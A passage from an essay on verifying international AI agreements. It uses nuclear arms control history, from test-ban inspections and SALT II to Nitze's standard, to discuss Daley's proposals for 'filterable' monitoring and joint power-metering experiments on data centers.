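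The history of arms control offers some support for this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* lists protecting state and commercial secrets among the main pressures on negotiators. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed START for counterintelligence risks as well as for monitoring. A second Uppsala University (2026) study of arms treaties found that oversight tends to increase only partly with risk, and more in the number of compliance measures than in how intrusive the inspections are. It concludes that rules on AI will most feasibly start at that lower level.

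The objection is weaker for satellite images, because the other side's satellites will photograph the roofs with or without a treaty. It still applies in part, since Daley's concern is about combining sources, and a power reading reveals more alongside images, hiring records and chip sales.

The choice between three and seven test-ban inspections was political, and Daley argues that any judgment that verification is "adequate" is political too. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasized how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a country that was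 caught.

Officials had reached a similar view of adequacy decades earlier. The CIA's *SALT II* holds that the purpose of verification is to secure the benefits of the agreement, "not to win technical, legal points", and that a verifier does not need to detect every small breach. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker accepted Nitze's standard but added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations. Neither standard follows from what sensors can do. Similarly, arithmetic can show what each false-alarm rate gives up in a data center alarm, but it can't determine whether 5 percent is better than 1 percent.

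Nitze's standard is also harder to apply to AI. Hidden missiles lost value because nobody could test them, so a small violation stayed small. A violation involving an AI model does not stay small, because the owner can copy the model. Daley therefore wants evidence while a run is under way, a quick procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

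Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the equipment collected and kept. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage of other information in six narrow tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a hostile state. The remedy for arguments about whether verification is adequate is to test evasion methods jointly, with agreed assumptions and published error ranges, before negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries did this for the nuclear test ban, although it took them two decades.

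The dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests suggests that the cycle can break sooner. American agencies disagreed for years about the seismic correction, and each proposed value supported someone's preferred policy. On-site measurements of real explosions then produced a number that the government accepted within about two years. Two governments could run a similar experiment on data centers without a treaty. Each would pick some of its own sites and meter their power for a day, while the other estimated the figures from orbit. They would then exchange readings. Both sides would learn how large their estimating errors are while revealing little beyond the power use of a few sites.
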